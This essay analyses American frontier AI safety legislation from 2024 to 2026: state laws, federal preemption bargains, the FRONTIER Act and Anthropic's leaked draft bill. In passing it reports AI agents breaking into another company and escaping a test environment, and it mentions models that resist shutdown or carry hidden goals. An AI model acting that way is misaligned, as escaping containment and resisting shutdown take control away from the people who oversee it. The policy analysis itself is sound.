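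Alarm can also lead people to do the thing they fear, as when founders who worried about AI started companies to build it. Telling people that superintelligence is close and enormously powerful may lead some to try to build it as well as others to oppose it, especially if the warning comes without a clear request.

An advocate who wants to hold firm without losing her judgment could write down in advance which results would make her drop the demand for a ban. She might name a method that reliably exposes hidden goals that developers have planted in their models, and that keeps working as models become more capable. Until such evidence appeared, her demand could stay just as strict. If she couldn't think of any result that would change her mind, her colleagues would have reason to suspect that the ban had become a sacred value.

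## The American record: what was traded, refused and won, 2024 to 2026

American safety advocates have tried both compromise and refusal. In the states, they accepted bills weaker than they wanted, and three became law. In Congress, they helped defeat or discredit a series of bargains over preemption, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier AI.

### What the states settled for

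California's first attempt, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, was the most ambitious. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. These duties went well beyond the annual reports that Soares remembered.

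In August 2024 Wiener made concessions, several of which Anthropic had asked for. He dropped a proposed state agency to oversee developers, removed criminal penalties for lying in safety filings, and limited the attorney general's power to sue a company before its model had done harm. Anthropic then told Gov. Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI still opposed it. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

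Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also protects whistleblowers. Wiener left out the limits on releasing models, and late in the session he removed a requirement for outside audits.

New York followed a similar path. The version of the RAISE Act that Salib defended would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Gov. Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with rules like California's. They gave up the restriction on releases, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which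 is shorter than California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires the independent audits that California had dropped, though the audits don't begin until 2028. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the companies disagree about it.

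*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills through June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, concludes that the strictest bills failed while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. But each law made the next one easier to propose, and Illinois has now added a duty that Wiener could not get through in California. This weakens the argument, which an advocate of firmness could draw from the CSIS finding, that compromise only puts into law what companies already do. The states seem to have strengthened their laws step by step, although the incidents of 2026 may have helped.

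Another California bill, SB 813, offered companies a different trade. The version that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given companies with a certificate a defense against some injury lawsuits. That defense comes close to immunity, which belongs on a list of terms to refuse. Anthropic (2026) likewise argues in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for Congress, that obeying federal rules should not shield a company from liability under state law.

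### Two setbacks

Colorado shows that a state can lose protections without any act of Congress. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued to stop the law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the state rewrote the law before any court had ruled. On May 14, 2026, Gov. Jared Polis signed the replacement, which relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many of the safety and testing requirements.

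In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which resembled California's law. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and those with popular chatbots to also publish plans to protect children. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate.

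A mild bill can still draw strong opposition, contrary to what advocates of compromise sometimes assume. HB 286 required little more of companies than they already did in California, and its author, Fiefia, belonged to the president's party, but the White House still rejected the bill outright in a letter. The letter did not hurt Fiefia with voters. In June he defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, and he plans to bring the bill back.

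### Preemption with nothing in return

The first federal offer, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, contained no safety rules. The House passed it in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and some other subjects. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later, after child-safety groups and others objected that the exceptions were too weak. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

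That lopsided vote mostly showed that senators would not defend preemption on its own. Ball and Leicht both responded in the fall by suggesting that Congress pair it with federal safety rules. Republican leaders instead tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill without a serious federal standard, and gave up in December.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to erase state laws.

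The order changed what both sides could expect if Congress did nothing. States would keep their laws but might have to defend them in court, and smaller states might decide, as Colorado did, that the fight wasn't worth it. A safety advocate who expected the lawsuits to succeed would have had more reason to accept a federal bargain. By late November 2026, though, California, New York and Illinois still had their frontier laws.

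### Audits in exchange for state power

Obernolte and Trahan proposed the first real trade in Congress on June 4, 2026, when they released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. It offered regular independent audits of the largest developers in return for a three-year freeze on state AI laws. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors wrote that AI policy could last only if "it's written by both parties".

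The companies also made proposals that week. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI suggested a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law. Anthropic said in its framework that Congress should not override state laws unless it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

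Many state officials objected to the freeze. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use it in court to strike down state protections. Fiefia later objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

On July 23 the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Their duties increase with company size and include audits, incident reports and published accounts of how each model performs. This version bars states only from imposing new duties in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and it expressly protects general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, and protections for minors.

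So the terms improved within seven weeks of the objections, which is some evidence that objecting works. But Obernolte and Trahan had released a discussion draft to hear complaints, as Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. Bullock had also asked them to fix the draft's preemption, which is different from vowing to oppose the bill.

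Safety groups still differed over how much preemption they could accept. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept narrow preemption only if the federal law met a list of minimum requirements. It also insists that the government keep the power to act when private auditors fail.

### A ban enters Congress

Congress debated AI in September but passed nothing. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers had approved AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Senator Mark Warner had published a broad framework in July that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead model testing, and Senator Maria Cantwell wrote one that would require developers to report losses of control. Neither became the text of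 a bipartisan agreement.

That month Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured computer systems, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. AI already speeds up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The ban would therefore cover existing systems if any one of these abilities were enough, but if all of them were required, a company might argue that its newest model lacked one.

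Members of Congress still proposed bills weaker than the ban. Rep. Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the ban, also planned a bill to prohibit self-improving models until federal safeguards were in place. Rep. Ted Lieu proposed requiring companies to maintain a way to shut their systems down. In November Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days to test each model, with a possible 30-day extension, and a company could generally release it only after following the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model.

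A review before release is a stronger measure than an audit of a company's safety plan, and this one had sponsors from both parties. We can't tell whether the demand for a ban helped by making the review look moderate, or whether the summer's break-ins would have led to it anyway.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It led to the clearest public argument so far about when a partial measure is worse than none.

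The draft would require outside evaluators to examine the largest developers and their models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department.

Stopping the model would be much harder. The department would have to identify a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, who would not have to defer to its judgment or the evaluator's. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would also have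 to consider how a halt might harm the developer, its users and the public.

Under the draft, no other federal agency or official could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. States would lose their rules on frontier disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and their legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model over the risk of a catastrophe.

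| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a dangerous model | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Who would check the companies | Auditors who meet federal standards | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| Whether officials could tighten the rules | Yes, through broad rulemaking powers | Hardly at all without a new law |
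| State rules on frontier disclosure, audits and incidents | Largely overridden | Largely overridden |
| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Kept | Removed |

The draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim credits it with good rules on company security and with provisions for models that escape containment and for AI that automates AI research. Under the draft, a court could also halt a model that a company used only internally.

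Bullock's criticism was the mildest. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz collected, he called the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and said Anthropic deserved some credit because other leading developers had done less. He liked its rules on continuing audits and auditors' access to information. But it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, and he thought a bill written after the summer's incidents should have gone further than one written before them. He also objected that without government licences, evaluators would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least demanding audits.

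Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, agreed with Bullock's analysis but judged the draft more harshly. He thought passing it would leave people less protected against catastrophe than existing law does, mainly because two of its clauses together would replace the states' power to stop a model with a federal power that officials could seldom use.

Eight states suing OpenAI asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The states may well lose, but under Anthropic's draft bill a court might have had to refuse such a request without considering whether the danger was real.

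Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some state would stop a dangerous model under present law, and a 4 percent chance that the Commerce Department would do so under the draft. The draft would then make a halt less likely, even though it added evaluators and reports. If the department's chance were 15 percent, the draft would be an improvement. Calvin expects the draft to make a halt less likely, partly because the legal test is so demanding. Another reason to expect this in late 2026 was that the department answered to a president who opposed slowing AI down.

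Mowshowitz went further than Calvin. He wrote that it was "not obvious this makes us safer than doing nothing", even if doing nothing meant no AI rules at any level of government. This is harder to defend, because with no state laws to lose, the evaluations and incident reports should help at least a little. His claim could still be right if a weak law made Congress think it was done with the subject, or if the ban on action by other federal officials removed a power they already had.

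The federal government had used such a power in June, when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The suspension also helps explain the draft, because the Trump administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and the company had reason to fear officials who could shut down its models at will. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic put its business ahead of safety. Bullock acknowledged that someone who took safety seriously might also limit these powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly.

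### Anthropic's answer

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on October 18. He said the draft translated the June framework into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted, partly because newer ideas such as pacing weren't ready to become law. The thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people came from California's statute. He said the draft included preemption because some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not also restrain regulation.

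Cimino conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. He promised to make clear that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. Anthropic would also reconsider the thresholds and look for ways to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators. He defended the need for a court, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and officials could abuse it. But he agreed that the standard shouldn't be so high that nobody used the power.

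Mowshowitz was not satisfied, and pointed out that the Hugging Face break-in would have fallen below the thresholds. He also thought that when a danger is irreversible, the government should be able to halt a model first and argue about it in court afterward.

Anthropic's framework had already suggested in June that an emergency halt could take effect at once and lapse after a set period if a court did not uphold it. This would protect a company from a vindictive official without making everyone wait for a judge. The framework also proposed exploring whether to license evaluators and assign them to companies at random. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, said that by the standard Anthropic set in June, a bill this weak should not have preempted anything. That seems right, and Cimino's reply did not really address it.

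Other critics thought the draft too strict. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said the draft's lower threshold for what counts as a frontier model could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian news report. Criticism from both sides doesn't show whether Anthropic had found a sensible middle. Sacks objected to how many companies the bill covered and Calvin to what it let states do, so Anthropic could have satisfied either without giving way to the other.

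Two days of public criticism led Anthropic to promise changes, though it had not yet made them. Anthropic is unusually sensitive to safety advocates' opinion because it recruits employees and justifies its existence partly by citing its concern for safety. The episode is therefore better evidence that firmness works on friendly companies than that it works on hostile ones.

### After the election

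In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat and will now vote on the federal version of those bills. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues.

The state results matter to the federal bargain because advocates who accept preemption give up more when states are more likely to act. In 2025 they would have given up rules that a few legislatures might pass. By the end of 2026, many more states had leaders who had campaigned on restraining technology companies.

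On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a new FRONTIER Act that would include floor preemption, expand incident reporting, and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. As of the last report, Obernolte had not signed on and Trahan had not released the full text.

Under floor preemption, if federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, a state could require a report in three days but could not allow 30. The rule is harder to apply if a state demands faster reports from fewer companies, or allows lighter audits but imposes larger fines. Somebody would have to decide whether such a law was more protective overall, and companies would probably ask the courts to do so.

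A floor also gives the technology industry much less of what it wanted. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, told a panel on December 1 that the real question was whether the country had a harmonized approach. Under a floor, a company could still face different rules in states that chose to be stricter. Alan Butler of EPIC argued that Congress could get much the same consistency by matching the strongest state protections, because states would then have less reason to go further.

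Trahan can probably pass her version in the House without Republicans. In the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate, Democrats would need at least four Republicans. They would then need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto. Trump might have signed the old bill to get its strong preemption. Advocates now have a better bill, but it may be harder to enact because it gives him less reason to sign.

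No agreement had emerged by December 4, when the Associated Press reported that lawmakers had not decided whether federal law should override state rules, or whether to create a new Senate committee on AI. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested that Democrats look for overlap with the White House's March framework. The framework asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI, none of which requires a rule on catastrophic risk.

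Nat Purser, whose group campaigns for mandatory audits, was more hopeful. She saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress" because the public was paying attention and the states were pressuring Washington.

### How Leicht's predictions fared

Leicht warned in October 2025 that the chance to pass frontier safety law would shrink after the midterms. That looks wrong so far. Advocates who waited saw the offer improve from disclosure to audits, then from audits with preemption to audits with a floor. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Leicht's revised forecast of January 2026, which put the best opportunity just after the midterms, fits events much better, but nobody can judge it until Congress passes a law or fails to.

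His broader claim, that Congress would turn to the harms voters noticed, has more support. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permitting and electricity costs that deals partly with data centers. By then the FRONTIER Act had been in a House committee for more than three months. Voters who told pollsters that AI influenced their choice had more chances to vote on data centers than on superintelligence.

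Leicht also predicted that super-PAC money would isolate safety advocates, but there is little sign of this. The FRONTIER Act gained 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and members introduced stricter bills during and just after the campaign. Meta, which ran its own political effort, withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterms, according to the reporter Teddy Schleifer. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz concluded that opponents of regulation were spending far less than they had advertised, while safety groups were stronger than Washington had expected.

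This is not a clean test, because Leicht described a threat made in private phone calls, which would leave no trace except a missing clause or an unreturned message. Researchers could test his prediction better by comparing members whom the super-PACs threatened with similar members whom they ignored, and by checking whether frontier safety provisions disappeared from bills on child safety or jobs. The public record is enough to reject the strongest version of his prediction, in which safety advocates lose most of their allies, but not the weaker one.

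Leicht also warned that frightening incidents would not be enough to produce good safety law. So far he has been right. Almost five months after the Hugging Face break-in, there was still no federal statute, though Congress was away campaigning for part of that time. But the incidents changed what people were prepared to propose, and they seem to have improved the bills. Even Mowshowitz accepted that letting a court halt a company's internal use of a model was a big improvement, and that such a rule would have had no chance earlier.

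### What refusal gained and what it cost

The federal offers, in order, show how the price of preemption rose.

| Offer | What states would have given up | Federal safety rules in return |
|---|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, mid-2025 | Most AI laws for ten years, or five in the compromise version | None |
| Ball's proposal, October 2025 | New laws on four subjects for three years | Disclosure |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | AI laws for three years, with broad coverage | Regular audits |
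| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on transparency, audits and incidents | Audits, incident reports and an emergency stop power |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Rules in the same three areas, and the power to suspend models | Evaluations, incident reports and halts by court order |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | The July duties, with more reporting and audits of self-improvement |

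Apart from Anthropic's draft, each offer was better for safety advocates than the one before. The clearest gain from refusing the first offer was the state laws. California, New York and Illinois all acted after July 2025, and the moratorium was meant to stop such laws. If advocates had accepted its five-year version, they would have had no federal safety rules and probably no state ones either.

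The downside is harder to see because it consists of protections that nobody got. If Congress had accepted a deal like Leicht's in December 2025 and the testing rules had taken effect six months later, they would have been in force in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in. Inspectors might have noticed that OpenAI's agents could escape their test environment, or they might have been testing for something else. No American law will require an independent audit of a frontier developer until 2028, unless another state or Congress acts sooner.

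But advocates probably couldn't have had that deal. Ball and Leicht were writing essays, and the preemption that Republican leaders tried to attach to the defense bill that December came with no serious safety standard. Advocates may, however, have lost something by refusing in the summer of 2026, when a bill with audits and sponsors from both parties was available. Even then, no committee had voted on it, and a law passed in August with a six-month delay would only have taken effect in February 2027. Refusing will have delayed safety rules by several months if Congress passes a stronger law early in 2027, or by years if Trump vetoes that law and Congress deadlocks until he leaves office in 2029.

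Advocates also had some luck. They could reasonably expect a friendlier House, because the president's party nearly always loses seats in midterm elections. But they had no way to know that AI agents would break into another company that summer, or that the heads of the leading developers would call for a slower pace. If the incidents had not happened and Republicans had kept Congress, the same refusals might have been followed by a weaker offer. We have only one run of events to judge by, so the good outcome doesn't show that refusing was wise.

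It is also unclear how much people who fear extinction contributed to the moratorium's defeat. Child-safety groups, unions, state legislators and conservatives who distrust technology companies all opposed preemption for their own reasons, and they would probably have defeated the moratorium without that help. Many of the safety advocates who fought preemption in Washington had also accepted heavy concessions in Sacramento and Albany, so the record isn't a comparison between one group that compromised and another that held firm.

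Nearly all of these fights were over preemption, where refusing left state laws in force, so advocates gave up relatively little by saying no. Trahan's was the first federal offer listed here that would have added audits while leaving stronger state laws alone, and advocates never killed such a bill because it fell short of a ban. The American record therefore gives some support to refusing a bad clause, but it does not yet show whether advocates should refuse a good partial measure in the hope of a halt.
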